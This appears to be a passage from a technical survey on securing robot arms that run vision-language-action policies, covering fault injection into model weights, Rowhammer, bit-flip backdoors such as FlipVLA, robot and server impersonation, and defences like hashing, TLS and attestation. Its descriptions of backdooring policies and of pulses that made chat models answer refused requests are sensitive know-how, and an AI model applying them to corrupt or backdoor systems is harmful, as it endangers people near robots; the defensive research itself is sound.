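TrustZone protects the secure world from Linux but leaves Linux exposed to the secure world, so an attacker who exploits a serious flaw in OP-TEE could gain more power than root. Vulnerabilities have been found in TrustZone systems, and Moon and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of them by Cerdeira, Santos and colleagues. Every trusted application adds code that could contain a mistake, which is another reason not to move large inference programs into the secure world. On Orin, only OP-TEE isolates trusted applications from each other, while Thor has Hafnium as a further layer.

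An attacker may not need a flaw in OP-TEE. ONEKEY's attack on Jetson disk encryption succeeded without breaking the hardware separation, because the trusted application had no way to distinguish an attacker's request for the disk key from a legitimate one.

ASGARD, AgenTEE and VECODI also exclude physical tampering and side-channel attacks from their security claims. Side-channel attacks infer secrets from effects such as timing or memory use. Someone with a few minutes alone with the robot could attempt both kinds of attack.

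### Camera images and motor commands

Running the policy in a TEE does not by itself secure the robot. If the example arm ran SmolVLA in a virtual machine like ASGARD's, Linux would still handle the camera images, the action chunks and the servo link, so an attacker with root access could tamper with any of them as before, without touching the protected weights.

Forough and colleagues also make the general point that protecting inference doesn't automatically protect a system's inputs, outputs and tools. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that users trust the normal world, which passes their requests to the agent. That assumption is reasonable if the goal is to hide a company's model from the device's owner, but it excludes attacks that compromise the robot at runtime.

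To protect the whole path, the virtual machine would need sole control of the cameras and the servo link as well as the accelerator. ASGARD's approach might extend to a USB controller that has its own IOMMU. The arm's cameras and servos all use USB, so if the virtual machine took over that controller, Linux would no longer have access to the images or commands.

But the USB drivers, the camera software and LeRobot would then have to run inside the virtual machine too, and a flaw in any of them could give an attacker access to the policy. The operator's instructions would still arrive through Linux's network connection, so the virtual machine would have to check who sent them. The protection would also end at the USB ports, so someone next to the arm could unplug the servo cable and connect another computer. If the policy contained a backdoor, running it inside the TEE would not stop the backdoor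 from working.

A protected path doesn't guarantee availability either. In ASGARD, the host can take back the NPU or the virtual machine's memory at any time. The hypervisor erases the data first, so the model stays secret, but inference stops. Under CCA, the ordinary hypervisor also still controls processor time. An attacker with root access could therefore freeze the policy mid-movement, which is most dangerous for a robot that has to balance.

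## Physical faults that corrupt the policy in memory

A protected virtual machine keeps other software away from the policy's weights, but the weights still sit in ordinary memory chips beside the processor. Electromagnetic fault injection corrupts a chip's data or computation with a brief magnetic pulse from close by. The changing field induces a voltage in the circuits, and a number on its way to or from memory can arrive with some of its bits wrong. Horvath and colleagues did this to the example arm while it was running SmolVLA. (They also used such pulses to make chat models answer harmful requests that the models normally refuse.)

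The attacker in the study can touch the robot but has no password, no network access and no way to run programs on it. The robot starts only signed software, protects its weight files against changes and has no open debug ports. Without these defences, it would be easier to replace the policy on the drive than to corrupt it in memory. The attacker needs a pulse generator and has to remove the heatsink or the enclosure to get close to the chips. Most of the experiments used specialist equipment, but a set-up costing less than $1,000 can also cause faults on the Orin Nano.

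The researchers describe a scenario in which someone does this during maintenance or while briefly left alone with the robot. Their experiments only partly support that scenario, because they worked on a developer kit with its heatsink off and a separate fan, and they logged in to it to run and measure the tests. On a finished robot, opening the case, keeping the chip cool and finding a sensitive spot would probably take more than a few unnoticed minutes, at least the first time.

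### How one wrong bit becomes eight wrong weights

Jetson boards encrypt their main memory, and this determines what a fault does to the weights. Horvath and colleagues describe the whole memory as encrypted by default, and Nvidia's *Memory Encryption* supports them. The guide refers to encrypting certain regions of memory, but on Orin boards, including the Orin Nano, one of these regions covers all of main memory by default. On Thor, a default setting extends encryption to memory outside such regions. Orin boards have had the feature since January 2023.

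The memory controller encrypts data with AES-XTS, the same method used for the drive, and nothing checks whether a block has changed here either. If a pulse flips one bit of an encrypted 16-byte block, eight of SmolVLA's weights decrypt to random values, and the computer reports no error.

The weights are in a 16-bit format called FP16, and a random FP16 number is usually far too large for a weight. The format has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent, which sets the number's size, and ten for its digits. About half of all possible bit patterns stand for values of at least 1, and the largest is 65,504. In the corrupted blocks that Horvath and colleagues describe in detail, all the original weights were below 0.05. If all five exponent bits are 1, the value is infinite or "not a number" (NaN), which is what a computer produces for undefined operations such as 0/0. One pattern in 32 has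 this exponent, so the probability that a random block contains at least one such value is

1 − (31/32)⁸ ≈ 22%

Without encryption, a pulse might corrupt fewer than 16 bytes and produce fewer NaNs and fewer very large weights. This could help an attacker, because more faults would pass a NaN check, or hinder the attacker, because the errors would be smaller. Horvath and colleagues leave the question open.

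### Faults that last for one inference

To measure the damage, the researchers computed each affected action chunk again from the same images, joint positions and starting noise, but without a pulse. They then took the largest difference between the two chunks over all 50 actions *t* and six joints *j*:

*Δ* = max |*a*ₜⱼ − *b*ₜⱼ|

Here *a* is the faulted chunk and *b* the correct one. The size of *Δ* and the shape of the movement determine the class:

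| Class | The faulted chunk |
|---|---|
| Detected | Contains NaN |
| Silent | Differs by at least 10°, but stays within the joint limits and moves no joint by more than 10° from one action to the next |
| Erratic | Differs by at least 10° and breaks one of those two limits |
| Small | Differs by less than 10° |

At 30 actions a second, 10° per action is 300° a second, so a silent fault can still cause a fast movement. "Silent" means only that the movement looks like one the policy might have planned.

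A pulse during inference usually corrupted only one chunk, and the severity depended on which part of the policy was running. The table gives percentages of all pulses, and between half and two-thirds of them had none of the effects it lists.

| Part of the policy | Detected | Silent | Small | Erratic | Erratic by 100° or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder, side camera | 17.5 | 7.2 | 11.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
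| Language model | 16.3 | 3.8 | 13.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Action expert, last steps | 24.8 | 0.0 | 12.1 | 10.6 | 0.0 |

In the first runs, silent faults typically changed the plan by 21 to 26°, and by 73° at most. The erratic plans from the action expert were jerky but changed by only 10 to 21°. A few pulses at the language model produced much worse plans, which differed from the correct ones by 119 to 359° and moved several joints at once. The arm carried them out in 0.5 to 0.75 seconds, and in the largest case it hit the end stop of its shoulder joint. In another case, it reared up and lunged towards a hand reaching into the box. Each time, the next correct chunks brought the arm back within about two seconds, without damage.

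About one pulse in 500 caused one of these large movements. If an attacker could disturb the language model in every inference, a large movement would occur about every five minutes, along with about 80 chunks containing NaN. The standard LeRobot software stops the episode at the first NaN, but the researchers changed it to drop the chunk and continue with the previous plan. With the original software, an attacker would have only about a 1% chance of causing a large movement before a NaN stopped the arm, and about a 19% chance of causing a silent fault first. The standard check therefore protects well against the most violent one-off faults, but less well against silent ones.

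Another simulation replaced one 16-byte block with random bytes, 4,000 times for each group of weights. A corrupted block in the weights of the vision encoder or the language model caused a silent fault in about a third of cases. In the action expert, a corrupted block changed the plan by 100° or more in 20% of cases when the error lasted through all ten refinement steps, but never when it affected only one step.

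The update rule *x* − 0.1*v* helps explain the difference. If a fault adds the same error *e* to the correction *v* in all ten steps, the errors add up to 10 × 0.1*e*, or *e*. A fault in one step contributes only 0.1*e*, and later steps may remove part of that error.

The simulation is a reasonable guide to the kinds of faults but not to their exact rates. Of the real pulses at the language model that changed the output, 52 to 66% produced NaN, compared with 19 to 36% in the simulation, probably because a real pulse often corrupts several blocks.

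### Faults that last until the policy is reloaded

If a pulse occurs while TensorRT is copying the weights into memory at start-up, it can leave wrong values there until someone reloads the policy. Horvath and colleagues tested this on the action expert, whose weights the GPU reads at every step of every inference.

They applied one pulse during each of 163 loads. Two loads crashed, and 17% ended with corrupted weights, which corresponds to 27 loads. Of these, 16 (59%) gave NaN, 9 (33%) gave erratic plans changed by 106 to 192°, and 2 changed the plan by less than 6°. So about 5.5% of these pulses produced a dangerous policy, whereas 0.2% of pulses at the language model during inference caused a large movement. The attacker has to wait for a restart or cause one before each attempt, but after a success the policy remains dangerous without further pulses.

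Very little of the policy has to change for its plans to become erratic. Each corrupted load had between one and six bad blocks, or at most 96 bytes out of 900 MB. In the worst case, one bad block made the policy give an erratic plan for all eight sets of test images and joint positions. The block's eight weights, all below 0.05, had turned into values such as −24,768 and −977.

The researchers let some of these corrupted policies move the arm. Every plan contained a jump of more than 10° between actions, and 83% went beyond the joint limits. None contained NaN, so the NaN check, which works well against one-off faults, would not have stopped the arm. Limits on joint positions and step size would have rejected every plan.

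None of the 27 corrupted loads produced a silent fault, but the researchers pulsed only the action expert's weights. In their simulation, silent faults came mostly from the vision encoder and the language model. A corrupted block there would presumably affect every inference too. The arm might keep reaching for the wrong place with movements that look normal, though nobody has yet shown this on a robot.

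Signed files and secure boot don't prevent lasting faults. A loader that hashes the weights correctly before copying them to the GPU would not detect an error in the copy.

### Bit flips caused by software

Rowhammer corrupts memory without physical access to the computer. A program repeatedly reads one row of memory cells, which causes charge to leak from neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. The attacker must be able to run a program on the robot. Someone with root access has easier ways to alter the weights, so Rowhammer matters mainly when the attacker controls only a program with few privileges.

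Memory has become easier to disturb as manufacturers have made its cells smaller. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar cite tests in which the number of accesses needed to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type. According to *TFL* (2026), the newer DDR5 is harder to attack because it has more countermeasures and because of how memory controllers behave, not because its cells are sturdier, and the Phoenix attack has still flipped bits in it.

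None of the studies discussed here demonstrates Rowhammer on a Jetson, or on a VLA policy running on any computer. The Jetson Orin Nano has LPDDR5 memory. Earlier Rowhammer attacks targeted phones with older low-power memory, and the recent attacks on Nvidia hardware targeted graphics cards with GDDR6.

Two groups have instead changed the bits directly to test what such an attack could achieve. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows all the weights and can choose which bits to flip. In simulation, one to five flips were enough to make policies that output their actions directly fail every time. Policies that refine noise into actions, as SmolVLA does, took about 100 to 300. On a real arm, a policy of the second type failed all 20 attempts to put a block in a bowl after changes equivalent to 100 chosen flips. It succeeded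 in 14 of 20 attempts when unmodified and in 16 of 20 with 100 random flips.

In *FlipVLA*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 68 bit flips to build a backdoor into two policies without retraining. When a trigger object such as a red mug was in view, success in simulation fell from 75–97% to less than 10%. Success fell by at most 1.5 percentage points in scenes without added objects, and by at most 6 when other objects replaced the trigger. A buyer's tests would probably miss such a backdoor, and so would a signature check. Gao and colleagues also tried to build a backdoor, using a different trigger and method, but their policy then failed even without the trigger.

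The two studies seem to disagree about random flips. Gao and colleagues found 300 of them almost harmless, whereas in the study by Zhao and colleagues 68 random flips reduced success to zero. The likely reason is the number format. Zhao and colleagues used 16-bit floating-point weights, in which one exponent bit can make a weight enormous. Gao and colleagues stored each weight as an integer *q* between −128 and 127, which the software multiplies by a scale *s* for that row of the network:

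*w* = *qs*, where *s* = (largest weight in the row, ignoring signs) / 127

However *q* changes, the weight can hardly exceed the largest one already in its row. Storing SmolVLA's weights this way should therefore also limit the damage from a magnetic pulse. It would not protect the scales, each of which affects a whole row. Gao and colleagues assumed that the scales stay intact.

Neither group flipped the bits in real memory. Gao and colleagues note that the GPUHammer researchers produced eight flips, about as many as it takes to attack the more fragile policies but far fewer than 100. The flips would also have to be in the right places. On a Jetson with its default encryption, any flip in memory would randomize a whole 16-byte block. This makes random faults worse, but it hinders these precise attacks because an attacker couldn't flip one chosen bit of a weight.

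### Detecting and preventing the faults

Horvath and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia on 9 October 2026, and Nvidia acknowledged them ten days later. A software update can't shield a chip from a magnetic field, but it can add checks. The researchers propose all the defences below in some form except the sealed enclosure, but they did not test them on the arm.

| Defence | One-off faults | Lasting faults | Main drawback |
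|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Corrects or detects small errors in memory | The same | Not available on the Orin Nano |
| Repeated hashing | No | Yes, after a delay | Processor time |
| Computing each chunk twice | Yes | No | Doubles inference time |
| Glitch sensors | Possibly | Possibly | False alarms |
| Sealed enclosure | Delays the attacker | Delays the attacker | Harder repairs |

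#### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits that let the memory controller detect whether the data has changed. Nvidia's *DRAM-ECC (Thor)* describes the version on IGX Thor, an industrial board. This version adds 2 bytes to every 32, corrects one wrong bit and detects two. When it detects two, it restarts the system and stops using that part of memory. It also checks the memory for errors in the background. In its simplest mode, it takes up a sixteenth of the memory, which would be 0.5 GB on an 8 GB board.

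According to a reply in the Nvidia forum thread *ECC on Jetson Orin Nano*, that board lacks error correction code (ECC), and the industrial AGX Orin is the only Orin model that has it. A reply in another thread, *Do Jeston series have error correction code (ECC)?*, also says that the other AGX Orin boards lack it. Other embedded chips do have ECC, including Texas Instruments' J7 processors, for which the company recommends it in *Enabling TI's inline ECC for DDR*.

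ECC should stop most accidental errors, but a strong pulse or Rowhammer can flip several neighbouring bits at once, and a code designed for one or two wrong bits may miss three or more. OSG (2026), a research computing network, warned its members about the *GPUThor* (2026) attack, which flips enough bits to overwhelm ECC on four of Nvidia's workstation graphics cards and can give an attacker root access. OSG advises keeping ECC on but not relying on it alone.

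#### Repeated hashing

The robot can find lasting faults by hashing the weights in memory again and again. Suppose it checks them block by block in a loop, a full scan takes *P* seconds, and a fault hits a random block at a random moment. The time *T* until the scan reaches that block is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to *P*, so the average is

E[*T*] = (0 + *P*) / 2 = *P*/2

This requires a separate hash for each block. With a single hash for all the weights, the robot detects an error only at the end of a scan. Half the time, the scan has already passed the bad block when the error occurs, so the robot doesn't detect it until the end of the next scan. The average delay is then *P*.

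For SmolVLA, a processor core working full time needs about 1.4 seconds per scan. A robot would probably give the task only part of a core:

| Share of one core | Full scan, *P* | Average survival, *P*/2 | Action chunks in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.4 s | 0.7 s | 1 |
| 10% | 14 s | 7 s | 11 |
| 1% | 140 s | 70 s | 110 |

The large movements in the experiments took less than a second, so even the fastest scan could come too late to prevent the first one. The most useful time to scan is therefore right after loading, before the software switches on the motors. This scan would delay the start by 1.4 seconds and should catch every fault of the kind that corrupted the 27 loads. It has to cover the weights as the GPU will read them. TensorRT may arrange them differently from the original file. If it does, the installer needs reference hashes for that arrangement.

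Horvath and colleagues suggest checking only the most sensitive layers to save time, but results from Gao and colleagues suggest that whether this works depends on the policy. For a policy that outputs its actions directly, protecting 3.1% of the weights kept the success rate at 60% after an attacker flipped 100 chosen bits. For a policy that produces actions by refining noise, protecting 14% of the action expert failed because the attacker switched to other weights. A magnetic pulse is less selective than that attacker, but for SmolVLA it would be safer to scan all the weights and to scan the action expert more often. Scanning the action expert's 100 million weights takes about 0.3 seconds.

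Hashing does not detect a one-off fault, because the weights in memory are still correct afterwards. It also gives little protection against an attacker with root access, who can switch the scan off.

#### Computing twice

One-off faults are easier to catch by computing each chunk twice, from the same images and the same starting noise, and comparing the results. This works only if the computation is exactly repeatable. The example robot's computation appears to be repeatable, since the researchers could recompute chunks and count those that did not change at all. Two inferences take 225 ms, which leaves time for a third within the 633 ms between chunks if the results differ. With the slower portable software that Nguyen and colleagues tested, two inferences take 706 to 914 ms, which is too long.

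An attacker could pulse both computations, but the random errors would almost never match, so the robot would still detect the fault. Comparing the two results does not catch lasting faults, because both computations use the same bad weights. Hashing the weights after loading and computing each chunk twice would protect a robot against both kinds of fault seen in the experiments, with no new hardware.

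#### Sensors and enclosures

Glitch sensors detect sudden magnetic or electrical disturbances and can restart the computer or erase its keys. They react faster than a scan, but electrical noise from the robot's own motors could cause false alarms. Erasing the keys after a false alarm would put a working robot out of service, so stopping the motors and reloading the policy seems a better first response. A restart can also be dangerous on a robot that has to balance.

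Metal shielding around the memory and a sealed enclosure make the attack slower and easier to notice, because the attacker has to remove the heatsink or enclosure first. A switch under the lid can detect when someone opens the robot. It has to work while the power is off, because an attacker could open the robot overnight and wait for it to start in the morning. The switch needs a small battery or a mechanism that stays tripped. After someone has opened the robot, it should not move until a technician has inspected it.

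## Impersonating a robot, its operator or its policy server

An impostor may be a device that poses as a robot to join a fleet, a person or app that poses as the operator to give orders, or a computer that poses as the policy server to send action chunks or plans.

### A false robot in the fleet

Robots that work together share information such as maps and directions of travel. *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (Kaminsky, Vékássy et al., 2026) tested how false members could affect a group of small wheeled robots that had to agree on a heading. Five robots were honest. Three malicious robots each invented two extra identities, so they appeared as nine, which is called a Sybil attack. Without protection, all the robots quickly adopted the malicious heading and crashed.

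A majority vote doesn't help when nine of the 14 voters are false, so the researchers instead had each robot repeatedly score its incoming links, using physical features of the radio signal that can reveal when several identities share one transmitter. From these scores, the robot calculates a range that very probably contains the link's true average score, and it accepts the link only once the whole range is above 1/2. The operator sets the acceptable risk of ever trusting a false link, which was 5% in the main test.

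The researchers ran 18 trials with this method and 17 with an older one, then replayed the scores from all 35 trials through both methods. The new method never classified a false link as trusted, and it needed an average of 40.3 scores per link to recognise every honest robot. The older method needed 24.2, but it let through an average of 70.3 malicious messages per trial, and the group always ended with an unsafe heading.

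In another experiment, the attacker sent data under a genuine robot's identity while three robots built a shared map. The map then showed an obstacle that didn't exist, and a real hazard blended into the wall. With the check switched on, the robots' map closely matched one they had made without an attack. Both experiments took place under controlled conditions, and none of the studies discussed here reports a fake robot in a fleet in ordinary use.

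### A false operator

People have misused robots by posing as the operator. According to Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army*, hackers took over Ecovacs vacuum cleaners in several US cities in 2024 and used them to shout slurs and chase pets. The owner's PIN gave little protection because the phone app checked it but the server and the robot did not.

Yarbo, which makes robots for mowing lawns and clearing snow, had a similar weakness on a larger scale. *CVE-2026-10557*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a login for Yarbo's cloud service that all users and devices shared and that anyone could extract from the phone app. *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory from the US government agency CISA, warned that an attacker could potentially send commands to the whole fleet.

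According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7368* (2026), Yarbo's cloud never checked which robots a user was allowed to control. Anyone with a valid login needed only a robot's serial number to control it, and the cloud's data stream revealed those numbers, so replacing the shared login would not have been enough. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-10557*, Yarbo replaced the app with version 3.17.4 and planned to add the missing check on its servers in May 2026.

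Authentication establishes who is sending a command, and authorization determines what that sender may do. Yarbo's cloud lacked authorization, as did the Unitree service that released a robot's key without checking who owned the robot.

### A false policy server

*Async Inference*, a guide from the robot-arm maker Trossen Robotics, recommends running slow VLA policies such as SmolVLA on a separate server. LeRobot includes the software for this. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), LeRobot versions up to 0.5.1 neither authenticate nor encrypt the connection between the robot and the server, and both sides unpack pickle data. An impostor server could therefore run code on the robot's computer as well as send it false movement commands.

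Some servers send the robot more than actions. In *Pixel* (2026), a system for mobile robots, an optional remote server supplies the normalization statistics when the robot connects. An impostor could presumably pass on the genuine server's action chunks and double only the scale *σ*, which would double every commanded movement. The researchers ran the policy locally in their reported tests, so the results don't show how a robot would behave under this attack.

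*From Prompts to Motors* (Shaikh, Varol and Virkki, 2025) describes attacks on a vacuum robot that received its commands from ChatGPT. The researchers intercepted and altered messages between the robot and ChatGPT, overrode motor commands and gave the user misleading feedback. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who replaces a command to stop cleaning with one to continue.

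None of the studies discussed here does the same with a VLA policy's action chunks. Sending a false chunk over an unprotected link should be no harder than sending a false written command, but working out 300 joint positions that produce a particular movement takes more work than replacing one written command.

### How a device gets an identity

To tell a genuine device from a false one, others need a private key that only the genuine device can use, and a certificate. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device, person or organisation. A robot can acquire its identity in these steps:

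1. At the factory, the chip creates a private key internally or derives one from a secret in its fuses.
2. The manufacturer signs a factory certificate that links the matching public key to the robot's serial number.
3. The new owner's system checks this certificate and asks the robot to sign a random number, which proves that the robot holds the private key.
4. The robot creates another key pair, and the owner's system issues an owner certificate with the robot's name and role in the fleet.
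5. The robot requests a new owner certificate before the old one expires.
6. If someone steals or buys the robot, the former owner revokes its owner certificate, and the other machines stop accepting it.

The factory certificate isn't enough on its own, because a stranger's robot of the same model has an equally valid one. A factory certificate also usually lasts for the robot's whole life, while an owner certificate might last a week.

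A short certificate lifetime limits the damage when a machine hasn't received a revocation. If certificates last seven days, an offline machine could accept a stolen robot for at most seven days, provided the machine's clock is right. But a legitimate robot that spends two weeks in storage will need help to rejoin the fleet.

### Where to keep the private key

A trusted platform module (TPM) stores keys and uses them on request without releasing them. It can be a separate chip or software inside a TEE, in which case it is a firmware TPM. Manufacturers have other options too:

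| Method | Where the secret is | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware TPM | In encrypted storage that only the TEE can open | Needs no extra chip | A flaw in the TEE could expose the key |
| Separate secure chip | Inside a chip with its own processor and memory | A flaw in the main computer's software doesn't reveal the key | Costs more, and someone could move the chip to another board |
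| DICE | In a device secret that only the earliest start-up code can read | Changed software gets different keys | Updates require new certificates for the changed keys |
| Physical unclonable function | In tiny manufacturing differences | No stored key to read while the power is off | Needs error correction |

DICE stands for Device Identifier Composition Engine, a scheme from the standards body Trusted Computing Group. At start-up, the chip combines its device secret *s* with the hash of the first program *p* that it will run:

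*c* = *F*(*s*, *H*(*p*))

Here *F* is a one-way function, so nobody can work out *s* from *c*. The chip then blocks access to *s* until the next restart and gives *c* to the program, which derives its keys from *c*. The program does the same for the next program. If someone alters *p*, its hash changes, and the altered software can't reproduce the old keys. Unlike secure boot, DICE lets altered software start, but other machines won't accept it under the old identity. An attacker who breaks into the unaltered software after start-up still gets its keys.

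A physical unclonable function derives a key from physical differences between chips that even the manufacturer can't copy. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026) reviews the kind that uses SRAM, a type of memory found in most chips. When the power comes on, each memory cell settles at 0 or 1, and slight differences between its transistors usually push it the same way each time. Temperature, voltage and ageing can change the result.

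Suppose each cell has a 5% chance of giving the wrong value. A 128-bit key with one cell per bit would be correct in only about 0.14% of starts (0.95¹²⁸). If the chip takes the majority value of 15 cells for each bit, the key is wrong about once in 40,000 starts. Real designs use more efficient codes, but they have to allow for heat from the robot's motors and years of use.

Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi consider these functions promising for large numbers of small devices, but their paper is a review and doesn't test a robot. They also point out that a device with genuine chips can still contain other parts that someone has replaced. This limitation applies to every method in the table.

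### Mutual authentication step by step

When a web browser connects to a shop, it normally checks the shop's certificate, but the shop doesn't ask for one in return. A robot and its policy server need to check each other. TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, supports this too. In simplified form, it works as follows:

1. The robot sends a new random number and a temporary public key.
2. The server replies with its own random number, temporary public key and certificate. It also signs everything that the two have sent so far.
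3. The robot checks the signature. It also checks that an authority it trusts issued the certificate, that the certificate is still valid and that it names the policy server.
4. The robot sends its own certificate and signs the whole exchange.
5. The server makes the same checks and looks up whether this robot may use the policy.
6. Each side combines its temporary private key with the other side's temporary public key. Both arrive at the same session keys, which an eavesdropper can't calculate.

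New random numbers in each exchange stop an attacker from replaying an earlier one. Checking the name on the server's certificate matters as much as checking the signature, because otherwise any robot with a valid fleet certificate could pose as the server.

The slow signatures are needed only once per connection. If a secure chip takes 200 ms to sign, the arm starts 200 ms later. After that, the sender adds an authentication code to each message, a short value it computes from the message and a session key. A typical 16-byte code makes the example arm's 1,200-byte chunk only 1.3% longer.

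### Replayed, delayed and relayed messages

A genuine message can be dangerous if it is replayed at the wrong time. If a robot checks only the signature on a chunk, an attacker could record the chunk that lowers the gripper into an empty box and replay it when someone's hand is inside. TLS prevents this by numbering the messages within a connection and using new keys for each connection. TLS's optional mode for faster reconnection lacks full protection against replays, so robots shouldn't use it for commands.

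TLS doesn't detect delays. An attacker who controls the network can hold back an action chunk and deliver it unchanged after the scene has changed. Chunks therefore need an expiry time as well as a sequence number.

Suppose the example arm uses a remote server. Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* (2025) reports a round trip of less than 100 ms for SmolVLA on a desktop graphics card over a local network. The arm numbers each request and records on its own clock when it took the images. The server puts the same number in its reply and protects it with the authentication code. The arm accepts chunk *n* only if both conditions hold:

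*n* > *m* and *t* − *t*ₙ ≤ 300 ms

Here *m* is the number of the last chunk the arm accepted, *t* is the current time and *t*ₙ is when the arm took the images for request *n*. The arm measures both times itself, so the server's clock doesn't matter.

| Arrival | Message | Images taken | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 ms | Chunk 1 | 0 ms | Accept |
| 728 ms | Chunk 2 | 633 ms | Accept |
| 900 ms | Copy of chunk 1 | 0 ms | Reject: the number is too low and the chunk has expired |
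| 1,900 ms | Chunk 3, which the attacker held back | 1,267 ms | Reject: the number is new, but the images are 633 ms old |

Chunk 3 expires at 1,567 ms. Chunk 2 contains movements until 2,300 ms, so the arm has 733 ms to request and receive a replacement before its queue runs out. The arm must make these checks before blending a new chunk with the old one.

The right limit depends on the task. A limit of 300 ms lets an attacker add about 200 ms to every chunk. In that time, an object on a conveyor moving at 20 cm a second travels 4 cm. A limit of 120 ms would cut that distance to about half a centimetre, but the arm would reject good chunks whenever the Wi-Fi was slow.

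The robot also needs a safe response when no chunks arrive. An arm that receives target positions can hold the last one, but a wheeled robot whose last command was a speed might keep driving. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026) analyzes threats to robots that use language models and notes that jamming the wireless link could leave the robot repeating its last action if it has no fail-safe.

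Sequence numbers also can't recover a stop command that an attacker has blocked. A remote control should therefore send a message several times a second that permits the robot to keep moving, and the robot should stop when these messages don't arrive.

In a relay attack, the attacker forwards genuine messages between devices that are farther apart than they appear. Suppose a robot unlocks manual control whenever the operator's phone is within Bluetooth range. Two attackers with radios could forward the signals while the operator is in the canteen, and every signature would be valid and recent. The robot can check the distance by timing the phone's reply, but radio signals travel 300 km in a millisecond, so the timing has to be very precise. Ultra-wideband radio can measure times to about a nanosecond, in which a signal travels 30 cm. A cheaper solution is for the operator to press a button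 on the phone before the robot unlocks.

### DDS Security and SROS2

ROS 2 programs usually find each other automatically through DDS. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes how a rogue program can use this feature to pose as part of the robot and inject commands.

The DDS Security extension gives each participant a private key and a certificate. Participants authenticate each other before they exchange data, then encrypt their messages or add authentication codes. A signed permissions file lists the topics (named message channels) that each participant may use. Like process separation, these permissions limit what an attacker gains by taking over one program. ROS 2's SROS2 tools create the keys, certificates and permissions files. Developers have to turn the protection on, and in its permissive setting a program without keys still starts, but without protection.

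The survey of quadruped robots also lists weaknesses in SROS2. The SROS2 discovery process reveals the network's layout to anyone listening, which can help an attacker plan an impersonation. In a 2025 demonstration, malicious software packages could steal SROS2 credentials unnoticed.

None of the studies discussed here measures how much delay SROS2 adds. A rough calculation suggests that encryption itself takes little time. An uncompressed image of 640 × 480 pixels takes up about 0.92 MB, which a processor core encrypting 1 GB a second could encrypt in 0.92 ms. Two cameras at 30 images a second would use about 5.5% of that core. This estimate leaves out the middleware's overhead, so a manufacturer should measure the delay on the actual robot.

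SROS2 protects a message only after a program hands it over. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026) compromised the software environment of a program that controlled a real Franka arm and changed its messages before SROS2 signed them. The arm carried out unauthorized movements in all 100 runs with SROS2 and all 100 without it, while the operator's display showed the normal task.

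The attacker in this study needs the victim to run a malicious package or container (a program bundled with the other software it needs), but does not need root access or the robot's credentials. Shen and colleagues found that about 4,400 ROS containers from outside the main verified publishers had 7.6 million downloads, around 10% of the total. They had no evidence that these containers were malicious.

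The researchers also tried to detect the false joint data with four automatic checks. The best, which had learned how genuine data changes over time, caught only 13% of the attacks, but the person or program checking the robot had no independent camera. Shen and colleagues suggest that a protected chip should sign each measurement, together with a counter, at the sensor, though they didn't test this defence.

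### Misusing a key without copying it

A secure chip would not have stopped the attack on the Franka arm, because malware with permission to use the chip can get a genuine signature on a false message.

The malware can also help another computer impersonate the robot. That computer starts a connection to the policy server and sends the compromised robot the data that needs signing. The robot's chip signs the data, and the server accepts the other computer as the robot. Once the connection is open, the attacker no longer needs the chip, because the session keys are usually in ordinary memory. Short sessions force the attacker to use the chip more often, and operators should investigate if one robot seems to have two connections at once.

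The robot can keep its protected key after the owner removes the malware. If the key was stored in an ordinary file, the owner has to replace it and its certificate, because the attacker may have copied the key.

A program inside the TEE can also refuse requests that don't fit its purpose, for example by signing only new connections to the fleet's own policy server. This prevents some misuse, but the program can't verify the joint positions in a message unless it reads the sensors itself.

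### When one robot acts for another

A warehouse robot might send a second robot a request to open a gate on the operator's behalf. The second robot can verify the sender's identity, but that doesn't prove that the operator approved the request or that the area behind the gate is empty.

The operator can solve the first problem with a signed permission that names both robots, the gate and an expiry time. If the first robot passes the task to a third, it should add a signed statement that grants no more authority than it was given. If it shared its private key instead, the third robot could do everything the first may do, and the logs wouldn't show which one acted. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) reports that AI agents in business software often pass credentials along chains of other agents with few cryptographic checks. Its evidence comes from office systems, but the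 same shortcut would be tempting in a robot fleet. Liu and colleagues recommend that designers treat delegated authority explicitly and assume that some robots in a group may behave maliciously.

A robot's signed report that an area is empty can still be false. The robot may be genuine but have a broken sensor, carry malware or misreport which model it runs. The radio check by Kaminsky and colleagues probably wouldn't help, because a robot that sends false messages under its own identity still has the expected transmitter.

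The receiving robot needs evidence that the claim itself is true. In *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces* (2026), drones compare the map data they receive with their own observations. This can expose a false wall in a corridor that both sender and receiver have visited, but not in a room that only the sender has visited. Before the gate opens, the second robot should check for people with its own camera.

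## Proving remotely which software and model a robot runs

A genuine robot can run an unapproved policy. Suppose a workshop has approved one version of SmolVLA for the example arm, and a technician installs another. The arm still has its private key and a valid certificate, so the workshop's other machines accept it as before. To detect the change, they need remote attestation, in which a device sends a fresh, signed report that proves to another party what software it has loaded.

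In *RFC 9334*, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023) describe the general design for these remote checks for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The robot is the attester, a server called the verifier checks its report, and a relying party, such as a gate, a policy server or the fleet's control software, acts on the result. The RFC gives the example of dangerous equipment that accepts commands only from devices that have passed the check.

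### One check, step by step

A measurement is the hash of a program or file that the robot has loaded. A typical check works as follows:

1. The verifier sends the robot a new random number.
2. The robot's TPM signs this number together with the measurements it has recorded since power-on.
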